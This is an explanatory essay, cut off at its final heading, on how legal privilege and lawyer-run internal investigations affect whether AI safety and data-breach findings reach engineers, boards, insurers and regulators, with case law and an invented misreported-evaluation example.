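# Privileged legal investigations of internal safety findings, and whether the findings reach boards and regulators

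## What is a privileged investigation, and how does a safety finding end up in one?

A privileged investigation is an inquiry that lawyers run for a company, or that others run on the lawyers' instructions, so that the company can keep the interviews, notes and conclusions from its opponents in court and from the authorities. American companies have long used such inquiries to look into bribery and accounting fraud. Companies can also use them when an engineer or tester makes a safety finding, which is a discovery that bears on whether a product or system may cause harm. AI developers test their models for dangerous capabilities before release, and a bad result, or a good result that turns out to be wrong, can lead to lawsuits. The finding then becomes a legal matter too, and the rules protecting confidential communications with lawyers begin to affect who hears about it.

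The older of these rules is attorney-client privilege. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Rakoff (2026) restated its three conditions: the communication must be between a client and a lawyer, be and stay confidential, and be made to obtain or give legal advice. Courts read these conditions narrowly because privilege keeps evidence from the judge or jury.

Work-product protection is separate and weaker. It covers material that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation. An opponent can get this material by showing a substantial need for it and no way to obtain the equivalent without undue hardship. Even then, the judge must protect the lawyers' impressions, opinions and legal theories from disclosure.

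In both cases the client is the company. Its lawyers talk to employees but don't represent them. The company alone decides whether to claim the privilege or give it up (called waiver), even when an employee spoke to the lawyers in confidence.

### Upjohn and the line between facts and communications

In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a company's legal privilege can cover communications between its lawyers and employees well below senior management. In January 1976, accountants auditing a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug manufacturer, discovered payments to foreign officials in return for government business. They told the general counsel, Gerard Thomas, who consulted an outside law firm and Upjohn's chairman. The company then sent all its foreign managers a questionnaire with a letter signed by the chairman. The letter mentioned possible illegality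 and told managers to treat the inquiry as highly confidential and send their answers to Thomas. He and the outside lawyers interviewed 86 people.

Upjohn reported the questionable payments to the Securities and Exchange Commission in March 1976 and gave a copy of the report to the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax authority. In November the tax authority also demanded the completed questionnaires and the lawyers' interview notes, and Upjohn refused.

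The appeals court sided largely with the government and confined the privilege to the "control group", meaning those senior enough to direct the company's response to legal advice. It feared that a wider privilege would encourage top managers to ignore unpleasant facts and would spread a "zone of silence" over the company. The Supreme Court reversed. The justices reasoned that junior and middle-ranking employees can cause a company serious legal trouble and are often the ones who know what happened. Under the appeals court's rule, a company's lawyer could speak in confidence only with senior people, who might know very little. The Court declined to write a general rule, but it listed what counted in Upjohn's favour: employees had spoken to company lawyers, on their superiors' orders, about their own work, knowing that the purpose was legal advice, and the company had kept their answers confidential.

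The Court answered the "zone of silence" concern by distinguishing communications, which privilege covers, from facts, which it does not. The government could not make an Upjohn manager reveal what he had written to Thomas, but it could ask him whether he had paid an official, and he could not refuse to answer merely because he had also told a lawyer. The IRS had already interviewed about 25 of the employees. The Court concluded that the privilege left the government no worse off than if nobody had spoken to counsel.

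That reasoning is sound for the case before the Court. Upjohn had disclosed the payments and listed the people its lawyers had interviewed, so the investigators knew what to ask and whom. But an authority that has never heard of a safety finding has no one to question, so its right to ask about the facts is worth little. In *Upjohn*, the Court protected the raw material of an inquiry on the basis that the facts remained available by other means, but its decision did not provide those means.

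The Court gave extra protection to Thomas's interview notes, which recorded which answers he thought mattered and what further questions they suggested to him. It held that such notes reveal a lawyer's thinking and that an opponent must make far more than the ordinary showing of need to obtain them, but it did not rule that they could never be obtained. It also left open whether the privilege covered seven interviewees who had already left the company. Chief Justice Burger, writing separately, would have covered former employees too.

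### Experts who work for the lawyers

Few lawyers can read the output of a model evaluation unaided, and the same was once true of company accounts. The leading case on outside help, *United States v. Kovel* (1961), concerns an accountant at a tax law firm who refused to tell a grand jury about his dealings with one of the firm's clients. The trial judge thought only a lawyer could claim the privilege and sentenced Kovel to a year in prison for contempt. On appeal, Judge Friendly threw out the sentence and sent the case back to establish the missing facts. He reasoned that if a client can speak to a lawyer through an interpreter without losing the privilege, the same should hold for a client who needs an accountant to explain their tax affairs to the lawyer.

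Friendly held that privilege applies only if the client is seeking the lawyer's advice. There is no privilege if the client wants only accounting work or the accountant's own opinion. The order of events also matters. A client's conversation with an accountant is protected if he went to a lawyer first and the lawyer sent him to the accountant, but not if he talked to his own accountant before going to a lawyer. Friendly admitted that this distinction might look arbitrary.

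*The Critical Kovel Doctrine Started With a Goofy Analogy* (2025), a note by the law firm McGuireWoods, reports that most courts have since dropped the interpreter analogy and ask whether the consultant was "nearly indispensable" to the legal advice, a stricter test than Friendly's "necessary, or at least highly useful". But the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware repeated the analogy in August 2025, in a dispute over an accounting firm's exchanges with a company's lawyers.

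In AI, the doctrine would plausibly cover an engineer whom outside counsel hires to rerun a disputed test so that counsel can advise on liability, but it would not cover the same engineer rerunning the test so that managers can decide whether to ship. Guidance from the IAPP, a body of privacy professionals, titled *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, advises companies to keep "legal red teaming" (adversarial testing done for legal advice) apart from routine testing, which does not become privileged just because a lawyer is present.

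Software does not yet count as a Kovel expert. The defendant in *Heppner*, an executive facing fraud charges, used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to work out his defence and then gave the results to his lawyers. Judge Rakoff found no protection because Claude is not a lawyer, Anthropic's privacy policy allowed disclosure to third parties, and the executive had acted on his own initiative. Rakoff added that if counsel had told him to use Claude, the tool might arguably have resembled a lawyer's agent. An employee who discusses a worrying test result with a public chatbot before calling the legal department is in much the same position.

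### How a company commissions an investigation

The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Recommended Practices for Companies and Their Counsel in Conducting Internal Investigations* (2020) describes the procedure step by step, but it focuses on corporate misconduct rather than unsafe products. The usual triggers it lists are a whistleblower's complaint, an auditor's or director's suspicion, a threatened shareholder suit, a subpoena or a press report. Apart from a few statutory duties, mostly involving auditors, the company can choose whether to investigate. The list doesn't include technical discoveries, so a safety finding tends to enter the process only once someone sees a legal problem in it, such as a false statement to customers or a broken commitment to a regulator.

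Someone must then decide how large the problem is. In training slides, the association of in-house corporate lawyers (ACC, 2023) tells its members that not every investigation needs "the bet-the-company treatment", and suggests weighing how many people are involved and how likely prosecution or lawsuits are. The general counsel can supervise a minor matter that does not implicate management. If senior people are involved, the American College of Trial Lawyers would take control away from management, usually including the general counsel's office, and give it to a committee of independent directors. This may be the existing audit committee or a special committee that the board forms for the investigation.

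The committee chooses the law firm. A firm that regularly works for the company is a doubtful choice because it could lose fees by criticising executives and may have advised on the conduct at issue. OpenAI directors Bret Taylor and Larry Summers interviewed several firms before choosing WilmerHale to investigate the board's dismissal and reinstatement of Sam Altman as chief executive, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* (2023).

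An engagement letter then sets out who the client is, which allegations the firm will examine and how far it may go. *CLE Relay Ethics in Investigations*, a set of training slides from the law firm Jenner & Block, advises describing the work as an investigation for the purpose of legal advice, to create and preserve the privilege. The trial lawyers' college recommends limiting the mandate at the outset to specific allegations or defined issues and confirming any extension in writing. For a safety finding, the wording of the mandate may matter more than anything else written, because lawyers asked to find out whether staff misreported a test can do that job fully without examining whether the model is dangerous.

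The letter also lets the firm hire experts, who sign agreements stating that they are helping counsel give legal advice. The college warns against using people who already do similar work for the company. That advice is harder to follow with frontier AI evaluators than with forensic accountants, because the evaluators who best understand a developer's models may well be the ones it already employs.

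The next step is a document hold, an instruction to the relevant staff not to destroy listed records without a named lawyer's approval. Counsel identify who holds relevant material, secure the electronic files and their metadata, and read the files before the interviews if time allows.

Each interview opens with an Upjohn warning, named after a Supreme Court case whose opinion contains no such warning. *Upjohn Warnings* (ABA WCCC Working Group, 2009), written by white-collar crime specialists at the American Bar Association, supplies model wording. The lawyer tells the employee that she represents only the company, that their conversation is privileged, and that the privilege belongs "solely" to the company, which may share what he says with the government without telling him. He must keep the conversation confidential, but he may discuss the underlying facts. *Upjohn Warnings* adds that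 the warning does not bar him from using those facts to report wrongdoing to law enforcement. An employee who refuses the interview can lose his job.

When the investigation ends, counsel report to the committee. The American College of Trial Lawyers favours oral updates during the investigation. It considers an oral final report, often with slides, cheaper than a written one and less exposed to later discovery. As a result, there may be no full written report for anyone else to request.

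### Why companies do it

The official reason for the privilege, as the Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn*, is that people tell lawyers more when the conversation is confidential, and lawyers who know more give better advice. The government objected that fear of liability would send companies to their lawyers anyway. The justices replied that such investigations would be shallower without the privilege, but they offered no evidence for this. The Upjohn warning also complicates their argument. The privilege gives the company a reason to question employees, but an employee who has just heard that his employer may hand his words to prosecutors has little reason to speak openly.

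Fear of lawsuits is the more practical motive. Jason de Bretteville, a lawyer who advises boards, told Bloomberg Law that boards favour law-firm inquiries because they identify internal problems under privilege and head off later complaints that the board did nothing. Prosecutors also give more weight to independent lawyers than to a company's own managers.

None of this guarantees protection. ACC tells in-house lawyers to assume that everything is discoverable, meaning that an opponent may get it in litigation. Material protected in one country can also lack protection in another. In March 2017 German authorities raided the German offices of Jones Day, the American law firm Volkswagen had hired to investigate its diesel emissions, and in 2018 Germany's Constitutional Court refused to stop them from using what they took.

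### An invented case: the misreported test

Suppose an AI company tests a new model on 200 tasks that would help someone build a biological weapon. Company policy requires extra safeguards if the model completes more than a quarter of them. The release report lists 22 completions, or 11 per cent. A researcher rereads the test log and finds 62, or 31 per cent, because a scoring script had counted 40 successes as failures. She emails her manager, who calls the general counsel. The general counsel asks her for a memo explaining what happened, so that the legal department can advise on the company's liability. Outside lawyers interview her and the script's author, then brief the directors orally. A customer later sues and demands all records of these events.

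| Item | Status | What the customer can get |
|---|---|---|
| Test log | Unprotected | The log |
| Email to the manager | Unprotected | The email |
| Memo to counsel | Protected | The researcher's testimony about the test, but not the memo |
| Interview notes | Protected | Testimony from the people interviewed; the notes only in rare circumstances |
| Oral briefing to directors | Disputed | Possibly the parts that are not legal advice |

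The log was created during ordinary work, and sending it to a lawyer afterwards does not "alchemically" make it privileged, as Rakoff put it. The email passed between two non-lawyers, and copying in the legal department would not have protected it. The security consultant Kip Boyle gave companies the same warning about records of adversarial tests in remarks to TechTarget. Both unprotected items date from before the general counsel got involved. If the researcher had phoned the legal department instead of emailing her manager, the log would be the only document on the list that the customer could count on getting.

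The memo has the strongest claim to privilege, provided its purpose really was legal advice. If managers had also used it to decide whether to pull the model, that claim could be disputed. The interview notes have both attorney-client privilege and work-product protection if the lawyers expected a lawsuit, and lawyers take care to strengthen the work-product protection. Jenner & Block advises interviewers to include their thoughts and impressions in any written account of what a witness said, which makes the facts harder to separate from the lawyer's opinions.

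It is unsettled whether a company must disclose a fact it learned only in a privileged interview. If the script's author admits to counsel, and to nobody else, that he knew of the error before release, the customer's lawyers can ask him about it under oath, but the company itself might not have to disclose it. Bloomberg Law's *Practitioner Insights* describes two readings of the *Upjohn* passage. One is that outsiders are merely free to ask the same witness the same question. The other is that the fact itself is unprivileged, even when counsel heard it only in a privileged interview. When a finding exists only in one person's memory, which reading applies may decide whether it ever comes out.

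The briefing to directors is the hardest item to classify, because a single meeting can include legal advice (counsel's view of the company's liability), facts (the score of 62) and business discussion (whether to delay the next release). Who attends can also affect whether the briefing is privileged. In *Ryan v. Gifford*, a Delaware case of 2007 and 2008 that the American College of Trial Lawyers cites, a special committee presented its findings at a board meeting that included directors who were defendants and had brought their own lawyers. The court held that the company had waived its privilege.

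## When do courts protect a safety review from disclosure?

The researcher's memo in the invented case was easy to classify because only the lawyers wanted it. With most safety reviews, engineers need the results to fix the model, managers need them to decide whether to release it, and lawyers need them to judge what the company might owe if someone gets hurt. Attorney-client privilege covers only communications made for legal advice, so when a document has several purposes, a judge has to decide which one counts. American appeals courts use different tests for this, and the Supreme Court has had a chance to choose between them but did not.

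### The purpose tests

The test most generous to companies comes from *In re Kellogg Brown & Root, Inc.* (2014), a decision by the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit. Harry Barko, a former employee of the defence contractor KBR, alleged that the company and its subcontractors had inflated costs and taken kickbacks on military contracts in wartime Iraq. He asked for the files from KBR's inquiry into the alleged fraud. The trial judge ordered KBR to hand them over, reasoning that defence regulations and company policy had required the inquiry, so KBR would have carried it out even if it had not wanted legal advice.

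Judge Kavanaugh, writing for the appeals court, threw out the order. He thought that when a communication has two overlapping purposes, it is often impossible to identify the main one. A court should instead ask whether legal advice was "one of the significant purposes". If it was, the privilege applies even to an investigation that a regulation requires. KBR had relied on in-house lawyers, used non-lawyers for many of the interviews and never told employees that the aim was legal advice. Kavanaugh held that none of this defeated the privilege, because the legal department had directed the work and the law requires no "magic words". He accepted that the privilege might keep critical evidence out of court, perhaps in Barko's own case.

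*Kellogg* therefore affects any industry whose regulators require companies to examine their own products. A company can be required to report a safety problem to the government and still withhold the files behind that report from people who sue it.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, takes a narrower view and treats a communication as privileged only if legal advice was its primary purpose. *In re Grand Jury* (2022) concerned documents that a company and a law firm had withheld from a grand jury. The trial judge found that the documents were mainly about tax advice rather than legal advice. The company and the law firm wanted the appeals court to borrow the "because of" test from work-product law, which protects a document if nobody would have written it in similar form without the prospect of litigation. Judge Lee refused, fearing that so broad a test would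 give companies a reason to "add layers of lawyers to every business decision".

Lee did see merit in *Kellogg*. He noted that it dealt with corporate investigations rather than tax, and he left open whether it is enough for legal advice to be *a* primary purpose rather than *the* primary purpose. In his view, the difference would matter only in close cases, such as when a document's legal and business purposes are equally significant. Safety reviews may well produce more of these cases than tax work does, because the same finding can concern both a design fault and legal liability.

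The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case and held argument in January 2023, according to *Ninth Circuit Adopts Primary Purpose Test for Attorney-Client Privilege* (2021, later updated), a post on the legal blog Federal Tax Crimes. On 23 January, the justices dismissed the case without choosing a test.

When an AI developer in California commissions a review, it can't be sure which test a judge will later apply. If federal law governs the claim, as in a securities suit or a federal criminal investigation, federal courts in the state apply the primary-purpose test, and it is unsettled whether they would relax it for an internal investigation. The Ninth Circuit keeps the "because of" test for work product, so a review that isn't privileged may still get work-product protection, which is weaker. State courts follow California's own privilege law, as do federal courts hearing claims under California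 law, which would include many claims by injured users. Where the developer is sued matters more than where it is based, and a Californian developer can also face suits in Washington or Ohio.

### FirstEnergy and the later use of legal advice

In October 2025 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Ohio, decided a dispute over one of the largest recent corporate investigations. In July 2020 federal prosecutors had charged Larry Householder, the speaker of the Ohio House, over a scheme to secure a $1.3 billion bailout for two nuclear plants. FirstEnergy, the electricity company that owned the plants, received subpoenas, and its shares fell 45 per cent the next day. Within a week the company and an independent committee of its board had each hired outside lawyers to investigate, according to the law firm Cahill's *Sixth Circuit Strengthens Privilege and Work-Product Protections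 for Internal Investigation Materials* (2026). Shareholders sued and demanded all the investigation materials.

The trial court ordered FirstEnergy to produce its internal investigation records. It found that the company had investigated mainly for business reasons, such as satisfying its auditor and deciding which executives to dismiss. The Sixth Circuit overturned the order, holding that privilege depends on whether the company was asking for legal advice, not on how it later used the advice (Goldstein and Kutcher, *6th Circ. FirstEnergy Ruling Protects Key Legal Privileges*, 2025). The full court declined to rehear the case in November (Bloomberg Law, *Full Sixth Circuit Passes on FirstEnergy Investors' Info Bid*, 2025).

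Goldstein and Kutcher call the ruling critical for companies that need to investigate possible wrongdoing, though their firm, Cooley, had joined a brief by 39 law firms supporting FirstEnergy. The facts were also unusually favorable to FirstEnergy. The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2025) quotes the court's finding that the company hired its lawyers "because of actual, not merely anticipated, legal and regulatory threats". A developer that finds a flaw in its model before anyone is harmed has no subpoena to show that it faces such a threat. Under the ruling, delaying a release on its lawyers' advice would not strip that advice of privilege, but the developer would still have to show that it was seeking legal advice.

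Protection also depends on the kind of document. FirstEnergy's lawyers analysed whether people had broken the law and what the penalties might be. A safety review is more often a technical account by engineers of what a system did and why. The nearest precedents for reviews of that kind are disputes over data breaches.

### What decided the data-breach cases

After a breach, a company hires technical experts to find out how the intruders got in. The security team wants the report so it can fix the weakness, and the lawyers want it because customers will sue. The table shows how five American companies and one Australian company arranged this work and whether a court protected the report from disclosure.

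| Case | How the company arranged the work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Two separate investigations, one for the business and one under outside counsel | Counsel's investigation protected |
| Capital One (2020) | Outside counsel requested a report from a security firm that the bank already had on retainer | Not protected |
| Clark Hill (2021) | Counsel requested a report alongside the work of the company's IT security adviser | Not protected |
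| Rutter's (2021) | An investigator examined a suspected breach | Not protected |
| McMenamins (2023) | Outside counsel hired and directed the investigator | Not protected |
| Medibank (2025) | Outside lawyers engaged the consultancy Deloitte for a review that the board had approved | Three Deloitte reports not protected |

Hiring experts through a lawyer does not by itself protect their reports from disclosure. The Federal Court of Australia explains why most fully in *McClure v Medibank Private Limited* (2025), a case about a health insurer whose customer data was stolen by hackers in 2022. Medibank's lawyers signed the engagement letter, which stated that Deloitte was working "for the dominant purpose" of helping them give legal advice. Justice Rofe ruled without reading Deloitte's three reports. She expected them to be "peppered" with such phrases, which she regarded as largely meaningless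 apart from the circumstances. The circumstances suggested that legal advice was not the dominant purpose. The board had approved Deloitte's appointment at a meeting where the general counsel was the only lawyer present, and its resolution did not mention the law firm.

Medibank tried to appeal and failed. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Medibank Private Limited v McClure* (2026), Justice Lee agreed that a lawyer's engagement letter is important evidence and can be decisive. But he wrote that privilege would become "a matter of drafting rather than substance" if the letter's wording settled the question.

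A privilege claim is harder to sustain when the experts already work for the company. Capital One's security firm investigated under a new statement of work that outside counsel had requested, but the law firm Baker Donelson notes that the tasks were the same as under the security firm's earlier business contract. Medibank did better with another of its regular contractors, Threat Intelligence. The contractor wrote one report on the breach under its standing contract, and Medibank claimed no privilege over it. It also wrote narrower reports that Medibank's lawyers used, and these stayed privileged, as did material from CrowdStrike and two other firms, according to Allens' *Mixed results in Medibank class action on privilege claims over investigation reports* (2025). So a company can use the same experts for ordinary and legal work if the tasks really differ.

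Which department pays for a review seems to matter less. Capital One's IT department paid for the report, which counted against the bank, and Baker Donelson now tells companies to bill such work to the legal department. But payment is not among the five factors the court listed in *McMenamins*, or among the points about the board's role that Justice Rofe held against Medibank. A company that only moved the invoice to the legal budget would gain little.

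Who received the report mattered much more. Capital One had circulated its report widely inside the bank and sent it to regulators. Medibank's financial regulator, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, suggested changes to the scope of Deloitte's review, attended five meetings with Deloitte and the company, and received all three reports. Deloitte reported its findings directly to the board instead of through the lawyers, and the chair met Deloitte's consultants without a lawyer present. Between four and 14 managers attended the board sessions. Justice Rofe observed that the directors wanted an "unvarnished" view of what had happened rather than legal advice.

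The claim of privilege failed partly because the experts were independent and had direct access to directors, and because the regulator had a say in the questions and received a copy of the answers. These are also features of a good safety inquiry, so the result is uncomfortable for anyone who wants safety findings to be shared. The appeal judges softened the point about the regulator, finding that its interest in the review could have coexisted with a dominant legal purpose. Medibank's findings reached its board and its regulator, but the company lost the ability to keep them from customers suing it. Those customers will receive the reports under a confidentiality arrangement, according to Medibank's *2022 cybercrime event*.

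Each court ultimately considered the report's purpose, and the most useful question was whether the company would have commissioned something similar anyway. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure*, the judge in *Capital One* accepted that lawsuits were likely but concluded that the bank would have needed much the same report to run its business. Medibank had told the stock exchange that it was commissioning the review "to ensure that we learn from this event", but argued that its lawyers needed Deloitte to translate technical material into plain English. Justice Rofe found that the review went far beyond translation, which two other security firms could already have done.

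In *Rutter's*, which involved a chain of convenience stores, the court rejected both work-product protection and privilege. When the investigator started, the company suspected a breach but did not know whether one had happened, so the court held that the company could not yet have believed that litigation would follow. The privilege claim failed because the report contained facts rather than "opinions and tactics".

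The choice of legal test could have changed some of these results. Under Australian law, the legal purpose must outweigh all the others. Justice Rofe accepted that Medibank had a legal purpose but was not persuaded that it was dominant. Under *Kellogg*'s reasoning, a significant legal purpose would have been enough, so Medibank might have won. The American breach rulings come from trial courts, which do not bind one another, and *FirstEnergy* is hard to reconcile with any that relied on how a company later used its report. Companies still have good reason to take the breach rulings seriously, because they deal with technical reports, while *FirstEnergy* dealt with lawyers' analysis.

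### Which AI tests would qualify?

When the IAPP published its guidance on privilege for AI red-teaming, no court had ruled on the question. Its contributors expected a court to protect tests that lawyers direct in order to advise on compliance with particular laws, though they offered no guarantee. Their examples are tests of whether a model reproduces copyrighted text or treats job applicants differently by race or sex. In both, a lawyer has to interpret the output to tell whether there is a problem.

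Tests for dangerous capabilities fit this pattern less well. Whether a model can help someone build a weapon is a technical question, and a developer needs the answer whether or not anyone sues. If the company runs such a test before every release under its own safety policy, it would have produced the results anyway, as Capital One would have produced its report. The same is probably true of routine monitoring after release and of tests that an outside evaluator performs under a standing contract. Under *Rutter's*, a developer that tests a model to find out whether it is dangerous will also struggle to show that it already expected a lawsuit over the danger. Its claim would be stronger if a customer had already reported an injury and counsel then ordered new tests to prepare a defence.

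The IAPP contributors recommend following Target's example and running two tracks. One team tests the model for the business. A second team, preferably from a different vendor, works for outside counsel and writes reports that tie each result to a legal risk. Only people who need those reports to work on the legal risk should see them.

In the invented case, this would leave the original test log unprotected, along with any rerun that managers ordered to decide whether to pull the model. A separate rerun for outside counsel, with a report on the company's liability for the false figure of 22 completions, would probably be protected. The customer's lawyers could still ask employees under oath what the model could do. The IAPP contributors take the broader of the two readings of *Upjohn* and think the lawyers could ask even employees who learned this only from the privileged report.

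Separate legal and engineering investigations therefore protect less than they may seem to. Lawyers can assess the company's legal position in private, but an opposing party can still obtain the engineers' record of the problem. This division is reasonable, and it does little harm to safety as long as the engineers carry out a full investigation of their own.

Companies have some legal incentive to let their engineers run their own inquiry alongside counsel's. One factor in *McMenamins* was that the contested report was the only analysis of the attack, and the judge concluded that the plaintiffs' need for it would have overcome work-product protection even if that protection had applied. A developer that stops its engineers' inquiry and leaves everything to counsel runs the same risk. The opponent's need could be especially strong if the developer had since altered or withdrawn the model,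 because outsiders could not then repeat the test. But an opponent's need, however great, does not override attorney-client privilege.

Separate tracks can also fail in practice. The company in *Clark Hill* had a report for counsel alongside its IT adviser's work, but it used counsel's report for business purposes and shared it widely, so the court treated it as a business document. Separate tracks can also leave too little in the engineering report. Baker Donelson advises companies to leave analysis and interpretation out of the unprivileged report, and the IAPP contributors consider it safest to tell regulators and the public nothing about the red-teaming, or as little as possible. A company that followed both pieces of advice would give its engineers a list of failures and keep the explanation with its lawyers. Yet Target won because it kept its two investigations apart, and that reasoning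 does not require a company to leave analysis out of the ordinary investigation.

### AI tools in the investigation itself

Investigators who use a chatbot to sort test logs or summarise interviews risk losing protection, as the defendant in *Heppner* did. A company can avoid two of his mistakes by having counsel direct the tool's use in writing and by choosing a service whose terms keep the material confidential. An AI developer can go further by running its own model on its own computers, so that no outside provider sees the material.

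Even then, the developer would be relying on a tentative remark by one trial judge, Judge Rakoff, about tools used at counsel's direction. The purpose tests would also apply. An engineer who asks an internal model why an evaluation failed, so that the team can fix it, is doing engineering work, and an opposing party could probably obtain the exchange as easily as the test log.

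## What happens to the written record when lawyers run the inquiry?

The data-breach rulings left companies unsure which technical reports a court would protect, and many lawyers responded by telling investigators not to write a report. The best evidence of this is *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), by Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, an interview study of people who deal with cyberattacks on American companies. The study concerns breaches rather than AI safety, but an AI developer's lawyers would face the same problem. Engineers need a frank account of what went wrong, but an opponent in court could seek that account as evidence against the company.

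### The interview study

The researchers held 69 interviews of 30 to 60 minutes each between 2020 and 2022, with a common set of questions and room to follow up. A companion paper, *Lessons Lost* (2023), by Woods, Böhme and colleagues, lists 28 lawyers, 20 forensic investigators (the technical specialists who trace an intrusion), 16 people from the insurance trade and five others, including regulators. Insurers pay for much of this work and keep panels, or lists of approved firms. The researchers approached all ten law firms that appeared on more than two of the 24 panels they examined, along with the heads of cybersecurity practices at large law firms and people recommended by earlier interviewees. They did not interview companies' own general counsel.

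Schwarcz and colleagues write that one researcher took notes and that they made no recordings, because early conversations showed that recording would make people uncomfortable or drive them away. Woods and colleagues write that they recorded anyone who consented in writing. These accounts conflict, but under either one, some of the quotations come from notes. The researchers sent all the interviewees a summary of the findings to correct, and coded the lawyers' answers to 24 specific questions.

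Of the 23 lawyers in the study's second stage, which dealt with legal advice, none always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half routinely told them not to. One lawyer explained that plaintiffs fight hard for a report, so "it's much easier to just say 'I'm sorry, we don't have one.'" An investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5 per cent of cases. Another lawyer said that about three-quarters of investigations ended in a written report before the *Capital One* ruling, and that at least three-quarters now ended without one.

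The last two figures are each one person's estimate, and the study cannot show how common the practice is. People chose whether to take part, and the researchers did not track how many declined. Practice also varied by type of law firm. Breach specialists that depend on insurers' referrals were the most likely to rule out reports; interviewees called some of them "breach mills". Large firms with long-standing clients decided case by case. A frontier AI developer would probably hire a large firm, so the breach specialists are a poor guide to what its lawyers would do. But large firms also tend to report orally. Schwarcz and colleagues cite a guide by one such firm, O'Melveny & Myers, that describes an oral report "where possible" as the convention in internal investigations.

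The lawyer's account of the change after *Capital One* also complicates the study's title. Reports were normal while that lawyer trusted privilege to cover them, and became rare after a court cast doubt on it. In *The Attorney-Client Privilege Is Under Attack*, a 2005 survey by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL), one respondent already discouraged clients from asking for anything in writing because prosecutors expected companies to waive privilege. In both cases, the lawyers put less in writing because they doubted that the protection would hold. Stronger privilege might not restore the whole record, though, because lawyers use some of the practices described below to qualify for the protection.

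### How the company loses what it learned

Lawyers are least likely to want a report when the findings are worst. Several said they might commission one if the company's defences had been strong, but would avoid it if the company had been careless or was likely to be sued. One said some findings are "just so bad that you don't want to reduce that to writing". Investigators said this skews a company's archive towards the incidents it can learn least from. Schwarcz and colleagues also cite research showing that most breaches never lead to a lawsuit, so the legal danger is often remote.

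Instead of a report, the company gets a phone briefing, a few bare slides or a lawyer's memo. Many of the lawyers thought this was enough. Investigators complained that lawyers garbled technical advice when they passed it on, and one asked how anybody was supposed to read out 7,000 internet addresses that a client needed to block or allow. The person who hears the briefing may also leave the company. Investigators said that without writing a report, they could miss gaps in their own work or fail to reconcile conflicting evidence. In the invented case of the misreported weapons test, someone writing a full account would eventually have to ask whether the faulty script had also scored earlier models, but a lawyer giving an oral briefing on liability for one false figure might never ask.

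When lawyers do allow a report, they edit it closely. One lawyer's rule for investigators was "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days with lawyers who did not want the report to call a particular server vulnerable. Lawyers have reason to guard against loose language and early guesses. One lawyer had seen a preliminary report accuse the client of "a pervasive culture of non-compliance". In another case, a chief executive decided that intruders had come in through the IT director's computer, until timestamps showed that the breach had begun earlier. But "vulnerable" is a technical finding, and removing it withholds information from the reader. A report on the weapons test edited in this way could state that the script counted 40 successes as failures, but might omit that the team's checks were too weak to catch the error, which is what a director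 would most need to know.

Recommendations worry lawyers even more. If investigators list nine fixes, the company makes three, and a later attack exploits one of the other six, the list is evidence of negligence. General security advice can also make a report look like ordinary business work, which weakens the claim to privilege. Some lawyers added that the recommendations were often boilerplate or a sales pitch, and some investigation firms do sell clients further products. Still, a written list is useful inside a company. Investigators said that IT directors use outside reports to get money from senior management and to check progress later. An AI safety team that wants more time for testing could cite an outsider's written recommendation in the same way, which would be harder if the advice were given on a phone call the team had not joined.

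The findings also reach fewer people. Most of the lawyers confined strategic discussions to a "control group" of key decision-makers, a term familiar from *Upjohn*. They questioned junior staff too, but often didn't tell them what the inquiry found. One described a call in which the engineers who knew the systems best answered questions and were then asked to leave. At the strictest firms, a lawyer had to be copied on every email and present for any substantive call. Most lawyers let investigators and engineers deal directly with each other on practical matters such as obtaining logs, but stepped in when the conversation turned to how the company had set up its defences. One investigator said that going through lawyers causes delays, during which some evidence disappears.

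Courts have encouraged this caution. *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026), guidance from Debevoise, the law firm that represented Capital One after its breach, still lists wide circulation among the factors judges consider.

Lawyers often prefer investigators who have never worked for the company, again because of *Capital One*. These investigators must learn an unfamiliar network while the intruder may still be inside it. They also depend on the law firm for their next job. One investigator said their firm trains new case managers to put the lawyer's wishes ahead of the breached company's. Others were wary of suggesting tests the lawyer had not requested.

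Apart from privilege, a good reason to hire a new firm is that a contractor investigating its own failure may play it down. Similarly, the author of a faulty scoring script in an AI evaluation should not be the only judge of what it did. But the law does not always require a new firm. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2022), in *Do the Legal Rules Governing the Confidentiality of Cyber Incident Response Undermine Cybersecurity?*, describe how the hotel chain Marriott kept a report by IBM privileged although IBM had worked for it since 2011. Marriott, its law firm and IBM had signed a new statement of work for the investigation. An AI developer could therefore bring in an outsider for independence and still let its existing evaluators explain the system.

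Running two separate investigations, as Target did, should avoid much of this loss, because the engineers get their own report. Yet no lawyer in the study recommended it as a way to protect privilege, and they generally thought it too expensive. One said the profession had misread the Target case. Payment-card rules require a merchant that loses card data to let a certified investigator in and to share the results with the card industry. Target had an unprivileged investigation because of this outside requirement, and its lawyers added a second. Without a similar requirement, an AI developer would have to choose to pay for the unprivileged investigation itself.

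### What insurers and regulators get

Cyber insurers almost never receive anything in writing from the investigators they pay for. One of the largest American cyber insurers sees a forensic report in fewer than 5 per cent of claims, according to Woods and colleagues. Lawyers fear that sharing a report would waive privilege, although several thought it probably would not, and no court had settled the question when the researchers asked. One insurance broker described lawyers who presented slides but refused to let insurers keep copies or photograph them. Most insurers accept this because they would also have to pay if a leaked report lost the company a lawsuit. As a result, they have little evidence about which defences work. After heavy ransomware losses in 2020, one underwriter rebuilt their insurer's approach to pricing ransomware risk from personal understanding, "not from real data".

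Companies give more information to regulators that can do them more harm. One lawyer always complied with requests from the Securities and Exchange Commission, because clients have to deal with it on other matters, while many considered requests from the Federal Trade Commission not worth answering. A state insurance regulator could threaten to revoke an insurer's licence and usually got the information it wanted. Another regulator had almost given up asking for reports because "most of the time they're not writing a report, and that's a shame". The regulator could still usually question the company's IT staff by phone, and found this enough to establish whether the company had broken the law. Working out how other companies could avoid the same failure takes more information.

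### How well the findings carry over to AI

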